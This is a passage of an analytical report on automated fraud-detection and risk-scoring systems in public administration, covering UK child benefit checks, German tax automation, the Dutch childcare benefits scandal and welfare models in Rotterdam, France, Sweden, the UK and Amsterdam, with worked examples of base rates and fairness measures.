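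By October it had opened 23,794 enquiries, and the press was reporting complaints. The airline data recorded planned journeys, so a family that cancelled a trip could appear to have left. Someone who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin, crossing the land border, had no recorded return. A payroll check would have cleared many of these people before they lost any money.

The National Audit Office estimated that 38% of the cases were ineligible, while 59% were either confirmed as eligible or cleared by the payroll check. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* reported a similar figure from a minister, who said that 14,994 claimants, or 63%, had been confirmed as eligible by 30 November. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* counts "over 8,000" eligible claimants. That figure probably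 excludes those whose payments HMRC restored automatically, which it said was about 40% of the eligible group.

HMRC attributes the lower share of ineligible cases to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The longer search period may also have contributed, because it included families who had been abroad years earlier and returned.

Even 38% is a high rate for a fraud check. HMRC estimates that fraud and error account for 2.0% of child benefit spending, so the travel data helped it find ineligible claimants. Most of the harm came from stopping payments first. If HMRC had written to everyone a month before suspending payments, it would have paid about 9,000 ineligible claimants for another month. At 2025–26 rates, that would have cost about £1 million if each had one child, or £1.7 million if each had two. HMRC estimates that this first round saved £60 million.

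HMRC has since adopted this approach. Since March 2026, it has given people a month to respond before suspending payments. It also restored the initial payroll check, excluded Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland from the checks, and began with only 50 new cases a week. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

### Germany's automatic tax assessments

Germany has allowed fully automated income tax assessments since 2017, without a scandal comparable to Robodebt. Under section 155 of its Fiscal Code, a tax office may issue or correct an assessment by computer alone, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Germany's general law on administrative procedure, which does not cover taxes, appears stricter because it allows a fully automated decision only where legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion.

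The return has a field where the taxpayer can note anything she thinks an official should look at, such as an unusual expense. Filling it in takes that part of the case out of the fully automatic process. She can also enter figures that differ from those employers and insurers send to the tax office.

The tax office also uses a risk filter to pick out doubtful returns. Section 88 of the Code requires officials to examine the cases it selects, as well as a random sample of the rest, which can reveal mistakes that the filter misses. Officials must also be able to select cases themselves, and the tax authorities must review the filter regularly. They keep its details secret where publication could help people evade tax, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it treats some groups unfairly.

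The sixteen states run the tax offices, and the share of assessments completed without an official varies by state. In the first years after the change, most assessments still involved an official. A tax office generally has to hear the taxpayer before it departs substantially from her return to her disadvantage. She then has a month to object to the assessment, free of charge, and if she does, the office must re-examine the whole case.

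### Data, rules and the burden of proof

The five systems used similar technology, so the technology does not explain why their results differed.

| System | What the data showed | What the law asked | How the person could avoid a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Income over a longer period, often a year | Income in each fortnight | Find old payslips |
| MiDAS | A mismatch with employers' records | Whether the person meant to deceive | Answer a questionnaire within ten days |
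| Targeted Compliance Framework | A failure without a reasonable excuse | Whether to cancel the payment | No way once an official had recorded the failure |
| UK child benefit, 2025 | Planned flights | Whether the person lived in the UK | None at first; payment stopped before HMRC asked |
| German income tax | Income over a year | Income over a year | Ask for an official on the return, or object within a month |

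The German row shows that a yearly income figure can be the right data to use, because German income tax is based on yearly income. Robodebt used the same kind of figure to work out what people had earned in each fortnight. Better arithmetic in the software or more accurate tax records would not have fixed that mismatch.

When an agency's data are not enough to establish a debt, the harm depends on who has to supply the missing evidence. If Australian officials had treated each mismatch as a lead and obtained fortnightly wages from employers, income averaging would have wasted their time but created no false debts. The scheme would also have been slower and more expensive, and would have lost much of its promised saving. Leaving recipients to find the evidence made the savings look real, because the people least likely to find their payslips were counted as debtors.

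The burden of proof does not explain every case. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, once the official had rejected the job seeker's excuse, better evidence from her would not have helped, because the program had no step at which anyone could consider it. To prevent that failure, someone would have had to compare the software with the statute each time Parliament changed the wording.

The comparison also favours Germany because German employers deduct tax from wages during the year, so many employees who file a return are waiting for a refund and can live on their wages while they dispute it. An Australian whose unemployment benefit stops may have nothing to live on during the four weeks before she can be paid again. A benefits agency that copied the German rules would therefore also need to keep paying people while it checked their cases, as HMRC now does for a month.

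## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It demanded back money many of them had been entitled to and, as with Robodebt, left them to prove they did not owe it. The authority also used a machine-learning model to help choose whom to check, which Robodebt did not. The scandal has become a standard example of the harm an algorithm can do.

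Accounts of the scandal often conflate three practices. The model selected individual applications for an official to examine. Separately, investigators targeted whole groups of parents, often because they used the same childminding agency. The third practice was a harsh reading of the law, which could make a family repay a whole year's benefit over a small fault, however the family had come to officials' notice.

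The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, from a third for high earners to 96% for the poorest. The tax authority pays it in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards, so parents owe the difference if they were paid too much.

### How the model chose applications

The tax authority introduced its risk classification model in 2013. The clearest account of it is in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision in which the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister. Each month the model scored every new application, and every change to an existing one, for the risk that it was incorrect. It used dozens of indicators, including the number of children. Officials manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores.

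The algorithm was "self-learning", meaning it adjusted itself from experience without a programmer writing each change. If it learned from the results of the tax authority's checks, which were strict about paperwork, it could have flagged parents who struggled with forms as readily as those who cheated.

From at least March 2016 until October 2018, the risk model used Dutch nationality as an indicator. Not being Dutch could raise an applicant's score in combination with other indicators. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted people with a second nationality as Dutch. A press article in the AI Incident Database calls dual nationality a major risk indicator. This is wrong for this model, but investigators did use dual nationality in their work on groups.

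Nationality has some bearing on the benefit, because a foreign parent must live in the Netherlands lawfully, but the indicator did not test for lawful residence. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that the tax authority could have asked whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or someone else with a valid residence permit. Instead, the indicator treated a German citizen who was entitled to the benefit the same as someone without a permit. The minister conceded that the indicator had no proper objective basis.

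Officials who received applications with high risk scores could not see which facts had produced the scores, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), so they had to search the whole file for a fault without knowing whether there was one. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected an application, and officials asked the parents for more evidence. Parents who asked what was missing often got no answer.

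### Investigations of whole groups

In 2013 the press revealed that gangs had been bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits and then leave. Parliament demanded a crackdown, and the tax authority began looking for organised fraud, including fraud by childminding agencies.

This work relied on people searching databases. An investigation might start because a childminder's recorded hours were inconsistent, or because someone had logged in to several parents' accounts from one IP address. Officials then ran a query on the people concerned, put the results in a spreadsheet and, if the suspicion seemed worth pursuing, wrote a short internal memo. They ran 213 such queries between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019, and asked for nationality in every one.

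Twice in 2014, after signs of possible fraud, the tax authority requested extra data on everyone of a particular nationality who had recently applied for benefits. These searches returned 6,074 people with Ghanaian nationality and 363 with Bulgarian nationality, some of whom may also have been Dutch. The tax authority argued that a shared nationality could point to organised abuse. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) examined the queries and found no support for this argument.

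When the tax authority suspected a childminding agency, it could treat all the parents who used that agency as suspects. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for its treatment of 232 families whose payments it had stopped while it investigated their agency. These families had come under suspicion because of the agency they chose, not because of a risk score.

### Repaying everything for a small fault

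Parents have to pay the part of the childcare bill that the benefit does not cover. If a parent paid this contribution late or not in full, or if her childcare contract lacked a signature, the tax authority could take back everything it had paid her.

Suppose that a year of childcare costs €15,000 and that the parent is entitled to 96% of it, or €14,400. She owes the other €600 but pays only €500. The childcare provider has then received €14,900, and 96% of that is €14,304, so a proportionate correction would be €96. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she had to repay the full €14,400, 150 times as much. A high earner with the same bill and the same shortfall would have received, and had to repay, about €5,000. The rule therefore created larger debts for parents with lower incomes, who were less able to repay them.

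The next step was also automatic in effect, though it required no AI. If the tax authority had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, it assumed without checking that she had acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Parents in this category were refused payment plans and had to repay the whole debt at once, so the threshold helped officials get through thousands of requests to pay in instalments.

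When parents went to court, judges usually read the law the same way. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held for years that the tax authority could not reduce the amount parents had to repay. In October 2019, although Parliament had not changed the statute, the court reversed its position and ruled that a parent who had paid part of the costs could keep a proportionate part of the benefit.

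### One family's debts

A November 2026 judgment by the district court in The Hague shows how such debts built up. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes the court's findings about a mother of three who received childcare benefit from 2006 to 2017.

The tax authority reclaimed, set off or withheld more than €200,000 from one mother over eight benefit years (2007 and 2011 to 2017). Some of this was justified. It took part of the money from her other benefits, such as those for rent and health insurance, so the childcare debt left her short of money for housing. After she separated from the children's father in 2013, the children lived mainly with her.

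The tax authority seized her wages from 2017 until 2022. She earned about €3,718 a month before tax and was left with €1,359. She told the court that she had twice lost her home because of the debts, and the State did not dispute it.

The first disputed benefit year was six years before the model existed, so a score probably did not first bring her to officials' attention. After that, much the same happened to her as to a family the model had selected. Officials demanded the money back, debts from one year reduced her benefits the next, and each cut made it harder to pay for the childcare her job depended on.

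### The fraud blacklist

The tax authority also kept a list of suspected fraudsters called FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening, or fraud signalling facility). Between November 2013 and February 2020, it used the list to process data on at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses, only some of which were childcare benefit claimants. Officials recorded both proven fraud and suspicions in FSV, along with requests for information from other public bodies, so a person could be listed because another agency had asked about them.

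The entries included data on health, nationality and criminal matters. Officials consulted them when they built risk models and when they decided whether to penalise someone with a tax or benefit debt. Officials could also deny people a payment plan or help with restructuring debts because they were listed. Most people did not know they were on the list, so they could not ask for a correction.

An entry could stay in FSV after an official had closed the file without finding fraud, and a colleague could read it years later as a warning. In April 2022 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the ministry €3.7 million, its largest fine up to then, partly because the tax authority had no legal basis for the list and had kept wrong and outdated information in it. The regulator attributed the violations to years of carelessness, negligence and discriminatory working methods.

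### Inquiries, fines and a resignation

In 2016 and 2017 four public advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. Ministers took years to acknowledge the scale of the scandal. Parliament appointed a committee of inquiry in July 2020. The committee's report that December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), blamed ministers, officials and parliament itself. It also found that the administrative courts had for years helped sustain a harsh practice that the statute did not strictly require.

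Mark Rutte's government acknowledged political responsibility for the scandal by resigning on 15 January 2021, two months before an election that was already due. It stayed on as a caretaker, Rutte's party won the election, and he became prime minister again.

The data protection authority imposed the first of two fines, €2.75 million, in November 2021. It covered the nationality indicator in the model, the use of nationality in group investigations, and the storage of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which the tax authority did not need. The data protection authority found the indicator and the group investigations discriminatory as well as unlawful, and the minister accepted its findings. Both fines went from one part of the state to another, and the parents received none of the money.

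In an analysis published a month before that fine, Amnesty International concluded that the model amounted to racial profiling. It called for a ban on nationality and ethnicity data in risk scores used to look for offenders, and for binding human rights assessments of such systems. The analysis draws on official documents, the data protection authority's investigation and parliamentary records. It documents well what the tax authority fed into the model, but does not measure how many parents the model selected because of the nationality indicator. Measuring that would require a test on the model's own data, like the one journalists later ran on Rotterdam's welfare model.

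A second parliamentary inquiry looked at Dutch fraud policy more broadly. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), concluded that parliament, the government and the courts had all failed to protect people, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

### How much of the harm came from the algorithm

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the press release for its report, attributes tens of thousands of false accusations to the algorithmic system. But the report itself calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not argue that all the harm came from discrimination.

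The government does not defend the model, which is the best evidence against it. For at least two and a half years, the model made some parents more likely to be checked because they were not Dutch. Payments stopped as soon as a parent was selected, before any official had found a fault. Because the scores were secret, neither the parents nor the official knew what had looked suspicious, which made it harder for parents to defend themselves. An official who receives only the worst 100 applications of the month may also assume that something is wrong with each one, which is a form of automation bias.

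The best evidence for blaming law and politics is the number of applications the model selected. At 100 a month, it would have selected 8,400 from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019. The government has recognised more than 43,000 parents as victims. Even if each selected application belonged to a different victim, the model would account for less than a fifth of them. Critics believe that the government recognised far too many people. If only half were genuine victims, the share would be at most about two-fifths. The real share is probably much lower, because some of the selected applications must have been correct and others must have contained real errors. This estimate assumes that the monthly number stayed the same, and it leaves out any indirect influence of the scores on other investigations.

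If officials had chosen the 100 applications at random but kept the all-or-nothing rule, they would still have ruined families, though different ones. If they had kept the model but corrected benefits proportionately, the parent who was €100 short would have lost some weeks of payments and owed €96. The model would still have selected her partly for her nationality, which would have been unfair, but she would probably have kept her home.

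The law and the people who applied it caused most of the financial damage. The model helped determine, in a discriminatory way, who suffered it. Political pressure affected both. The tax authority had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs. This gave it an incentive, which a fairer model would not have removed, to reclaim large sums whether or not an accusation was correct.

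### Compensation in 2026

Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply for compensation, and about 69,000 did. By February 2026 the government had assessed all of them and recognised more than 43,000 as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Each received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400. About 7,400 parents had objections pending against their assessments.

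Parents who lost more, such as a house or a job, can claim for additional damage. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that by March about 19,000 had claimed and 3,300 had received compensation. About 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all. The government asked them to switch to one of two faster routes: its own online service, MijnHerstel, or SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien that interviews each family.

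Four in five parents chose SGH, although it takes about 180 days, compared with 45 for MijnHerstel, according to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*. People harmed by an impersonal procedure may prefer to talk to someone. But SGH was completing only about 300 claims a month in September, and the government needed at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At 300 a month, the same claims would take until the summer of 2029. Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that parliament had lost patience and that the government was likely to miss the deadline.

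The government expects the whole operation to cost no more than €11.6 billion, according to its answers in the Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). That is about €270,000 for each recognised parent. Payments after assessment account for only about €1.7 billion. The rest must cover additional damage, debts, payments to children, municipal help and administration. Delays have also left money unspent. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Totale kaalslag* (2026) cites a figure of €599 million from the government's autumn budget update for 2026.

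Critics say the compensation scheme has paid some people too much and others too little. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that the extra cases delayed help for genuine victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back. Joop's opinion piece *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel* objects that fixed sums treat a parent who spent two years in trouble the same as one who spent sixteen.

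Both criticisms may be right, because a flat payment of €30,000 is far more than some parents lost and far less than the loss of a house. The government chose it to pay people quickly. A scheme that examined every loss first would have been hard to defend after the tax authority had spent years demanding proof from parents and disbelieving it, but the flat sum only postponed the difficult cases.

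Children's claims are now adding to these cases. The mother in the Hague judgment had received €197,092, all of which she said went on debts, and her three children had received €22,000 between them under a separate scheme. On 25 November 2026 the court held the State liable to the children too. The benefit rules protect only the parent who applies, but the Convention on the Rights of the Child requires the government to consider children's interests, and the government could have foreseen what mounting debts would do to the whole family. The court called the family's case exceptional, so other children will have to show that the State was also careless towards them and which of their losses the debts caused. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti put questions about the ruling to the state secretary on 3 December (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

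## Scores that choose whom to investigate, tested against data

Amnesty International did not test the Dutch childcare model on real data. The evidence about several other systems is better, because journalists, researchers or the agencies themselves obtained the code or the results of the investigations. All but one of these systems score people to choose whom an official will check, and the other looks for undeclared swimming pools.

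### Learning from past investigations

An agency builds a risk score from the records of people it has already investigated. It labels each old case by its result, such as "error found" or "no error found", and adds what it knew about the person beforehand. Software then looks for combinations of facts that are more common in cases with errors. When someone new applies, the software compares that person's details with these patterns and produces a number, usually between 0 and 1. The agency investigates everyone who scores above a chosen threshold, or works down a list ranked by score.

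Rotterdam used such a score from 2017 to 2021 for its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes a model made of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts people with up to nine questions, such as whether the recipient is a woman, and corrects some of the mistakes of earlier trees. The model used 315 facts about each person, including caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. Each year the city investigated the people with the highest scores, 1,000 of them on average.

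The old cases are a biased sample because agencies rarely choose whom to investigate at random. Rotterdam made some random checks, but it also followed anonymous tips and investigated particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in its training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of those it checked at random.

Uneven selection can create a pattern that does not exist among claimants as a whole. Imagine a city where 20% of claimants make errors, men and women alike. Officials check 100 men at random and find 20 errors. They also check 100 women, all chosen because of tips, and find 50. Software trained on these 200 cases would rate women as two and a half times as risky as men. Officials would then investigate more women, and the errors they found would go into the next version of the score.

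The data may also include very few people from some groups. A representative sample for Rotterdam would have included about 880 people under 27, but the training data had 52. Age was nevertheless the most important variable in the model, and being young raised a person's score.

### Why most of the people flagged are innocent

Take 10,000 claimants, of whom 3%, or 300, have an error in their claim. A score catches 70% of those errors and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else:

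errors caught = 0.70 × 300 = 210

people wrongly flagged = 0.20 × 9,700 = 1,940

The score selects 2,150 people, and about 90% of them have done nothing wrong. Checking 2,150 people at random would find only about 65 errors, so an agency could still truthfully announce that its score was three times as effective as random checks.

As with the screen for rigged tenders, most of the flags are wrong because few claimants have an error. Even if the score wrongly flagged only 5% of the innocent claimants, 485 of the 695 people selected would be innocent.

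A base rate of 3% is realistic. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, told the city that roughly 3% of welfare applications were fraudulent.

### Two measures of fairness

A score can make more mistakes about one group than another, but there are different ways to count the mistakes. Two common measures are:

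false positive rate = people wrongly flagged ÷ all people without an error

precision = people correctly flagged ÷ all people flagged

Equal false positive rates mean that an innocent woman is as likely to be investigated as an innocent man. Equal precision means that a flagged woman is as likely to have made an error as a flagged man. These two standards of fairness conflict when errors are more common in one group. In this example, each group has 1,000 people, and in both groups the score catches 70% of the errors and flags 20% of the innocent people.

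| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an error | 30 | 60 |
| Errors caught | 21 | 42 |
| People wrongly flagged | 194 | 188 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 9.8% | 18.3% |

A flag is right about one time in ten for group A and almost one time in five for group B. The agency could make precision more equal by requiring a higher score before it investigated anyone in group A, but innocent people would then be more likely to be investigated in group B than in group A. If it kept the false positive rate at 20% for both groups, it could equalise precision only by making the score worse for group B, so that it caught about 34% of the errors there instead of 70%.

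Someone therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* notes that governments often prefer to measure how reliable the flags are, while civil rights groups look at who bears the burden of investigations.

### Rotterdam and France: code without outcomes

Rotterdam gave Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED its model in 2022, after more than a year of requests. It refused to release the training data but accidentally included them in the code for some charts. The journalists could therefore run real cases through the real model in their 2023 investigation.

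The journalists first compared the scores of existing groups. They then copied the data and changed one fact for everybody, for example making everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other. Any difference in scores between the copies came from how the model treated that fact. People who struggled with Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people who spoke it well. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men, and people with financial problems more than twice as likely as people without them. When the journalists changed several facts at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

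The journalists could not calculate false positive rates or precision from these comparisons because they did not know who had broken a rule. If young people or parents do make more errors, a score that works will select more of them. The language results are harder to excuse, since the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination on the basis of origin.

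The model was not very good at finding errors either. In its own evaluation, Rotterdam found it only 50% more accurate than random selection. If random checks found a breach in 21% of cases, checks on people selected by the model would find one in about 32%, and about two-thirds of those selected would have no breach. The city had also written a program to test whether some groups were overrepresented among the high scores, but confirmed that it had not used the program.

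Rotterdam changed the model's variables four times and suspended it in 2021, after auditors and its own checks found a risk of bias that it could not remove. It later accepted the journalists' main findings.

In France, the national family benefits agency, CNAF, scores millions of households to choose whose claims to check. In older versions of the code, which the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published in 2023, low income, unemployment and working while receiving a disability allowance all raised the score. People in these situations may well make more mistakes, because their benefits depend on income that changes often and that they must report. But they are also the people the benefits are meant for, and the score burdens them with more checks because the rules are complex.

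Journalists never obtained the outcomes of CNAF's investigations, so outsiders could not measure how often the score was wrong about each group. CNAF confirmed that it had never audited the model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. By June 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the score discriminated against people with low incomes and people with disabilities.

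### Sweden: outcomes without code

Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, used machine learning to check claims for temporary parental allowance, which compensates parents who miss work to care for a sick child. The agency refused to release the code, the inputs or even the number of people flagged. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet instead got data from the agency's supervisor, which had studied the model in 2018.

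The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model selected 5,082 of the people investigated, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases showed the rate of mistakes in each group, which is missing for Rotterdam and France. The table gives the ratio of each group's figure to that of the opposite group, so 2 means twice as high.

| Group and comparison | Chance of selection | False positive rate | Precision |
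|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 | More than 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median, compared with above | 3.0 | More than 3 | 1.09 |

The results for women are the clearest evidence of unfairness. Women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, but the model selected more of them and was right about them slightly less often. The other three rows show the conflict between the two measures in real data. Innocent people with a foreign background were more likely to be flagged than innocent people with a Swedish background, but flags on people with a Swedish background were more likely to be wrong.

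The model selected only about one in 190 applicants, so the risk for an innocent parent was small in every group. The data were also seven years old when the journalists published their findings in 2024. The agency would not supply newer figures, saying they could help people avoid detection.

Försäkringskassan did not dispute the analysis. It argued that selection was not a disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision. That is hard to accept, since an investigation is intrusive and can leave a family without money it is owed. The agency had written a procedure for checking equal treatment that required a closer look at a group only if, for example, its share among those selected was at least double, or at most half, its share in the random sample. The model passed when Lighthouse Reports applied this procedure to the 2017 data.

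The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). Försäkringskassan replied in September that it had stopped using the model about a month earlier, and IMY closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model was lawful. Försäkringskassan told Computer Weekly, in *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, that it had stopped to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law. It had no plans to bring the model back because employers now report absences, and it expected those data to be fairly accurate.

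An employer's record of whether a parent was at work is direct evidence about her claim, unlike her education. The agency has taken a similar approach to sickness benefit since October 2025. According to Försäkringskassan's *Redovisning av plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026), a fixed-rule system picks out cases and the tax agency then checks whether an employer paid the person for the same period. Staff examine each match before calling it an overpayment, because it may have an innocent explanation.

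### The UK department's test of its own model

People who claim universal credit can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score these requests for fraud risk and sends the riskiest to an official, who approves or refuses them. An analysis of the model's fairness from February 2024 found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The DWP first released the analysis to a campaign group, the Public Law Project.

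DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fuller assessment published in July 2025, covered the year to March 2025. It compared how often the model referred claimants from different groups and how often officials then refused the advance. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal, so the model was more often wrong about the older group. Claimants over 65 were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, though they made up only 0.1% of the data.

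Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be referred as UK nationals, and officials refused about the same proportion of referred requests from each group. The model's precision was therefore similar for both groups, but officials would also have held up about 2.27 times as large a share of honest requests from non-UK nationals.

The model could produce such a gap without using nationality, since other facts about a claim may be more common among foreigners. According to IMA (2026), a report by the body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, DWP showed the body data that could not be published and assured it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model.

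DWP concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal. It promised to retrain the model and kept using it. It pointed out that honest claimants whom the model flagged typically waited only one extra day, and that officials were not told the model had sent them the case. But DWP counted a referral as correct if an official refused the advance, even though officials can be wrong. It also could not test for differences by ethnicity or sex, because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions.

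DWP calls the model about three times as effective as random selection. As the earlier example shows, such a ratio is little guide to how many honest people are referred for investigation. DWP withholds the number of referrals from *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model's entry in a public register of government algorithms. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that correct referrals led to about 2,300 refusals a year, or less than 0.2% of applications. The average advance is about £570, so if the refused advances were of average size, the model would have stopped about £1.3 million in payments a year. This figure excludes fraud the model may have deterred and any later benefits that false claimants would have received.

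### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about most of these problems when it began designing its own model in 2019. Caseworkers there review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes without warning. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted software to take over the first review so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a higher proportion of investigations. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

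The model, Smart Check, learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as facts that might stand in for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each fact adds to the score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department, where one employee checked whether it was worth investigating and another carried out the investigation. A third employee, from the income department, made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register.

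In 2022 the city tested the model on applications it had already received. Investigators re-examined the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The figures for the original model led to different verdicts depending on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
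| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. Amsterdam chose the share of all applicants wrongly flagged as its measure, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were wrongly flagged almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

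The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. They were biased too, but in the other direction, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed the weight of each old case in training. They gave less weight to cases of non-Western applicants with serious errors and more to those of Western applicants with serious errors, and did the opposite for cases that had not merited investigation. This weakened the link between a non-Western nationality and a high score, even though nationality was not an input to the model. The gap in wrong flags almost disappeared, and the city's tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision widened, as did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

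In spring and summer 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first test.

The system probably flagged too many people because its threshold suited the training data, in which more than half of the cases had merited investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so that threshold would have been too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports points out that raising it could have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The correction may have gone too far, or the gap may partly reflect chance. If half the applicants were women and about 15% of all applicants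 were wrongly flagged, as in the earlier test, a 22% difference would mean roughly 132 women and 108 men wrongly flagged, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. He conceded that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, cancelled the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

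The city's advisers had disagreed from the start. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought no technical correction could make it acceptable. He objected to judging people by the past behaviour of others, and warned that correcting the model for migrants as a whole might leave it unfair to migrant women.

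The Participation Council opposed it too. Its 15 members include benefit recipients and their advocates, and their comments persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. In March 2022 the council nevertheless asked the city to stop, saying the algorithm was disproportionate because so few applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said, "We distrusted it from the start." She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lag behind prices and with the constant demand for documents. De Koning believed the council would never have accepted the model, because its members feared another national scandal.

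Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, regretted that the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. He has a point, since cancelling Smart Check did not make the remaining process fair. But the decision was justified regardless of the fairness dispute, because the model was supposed to reduce investigations and find errors more reliably, and it did neither. The caseworker process had known faults but was at least no worse in those two respects, and the city could have improved it without a model. The city's promised report on human bias had been postponed several times by June 2025.

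Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had supported the project, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart suggested using such software instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

### Choosing what to predict in American tax audits

A score can also treat groups differently because of what it is designed to predict. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues examined about 148 million American tax returns and 780,000 audits for tax year 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The range reflects uncertainty in estimating race.

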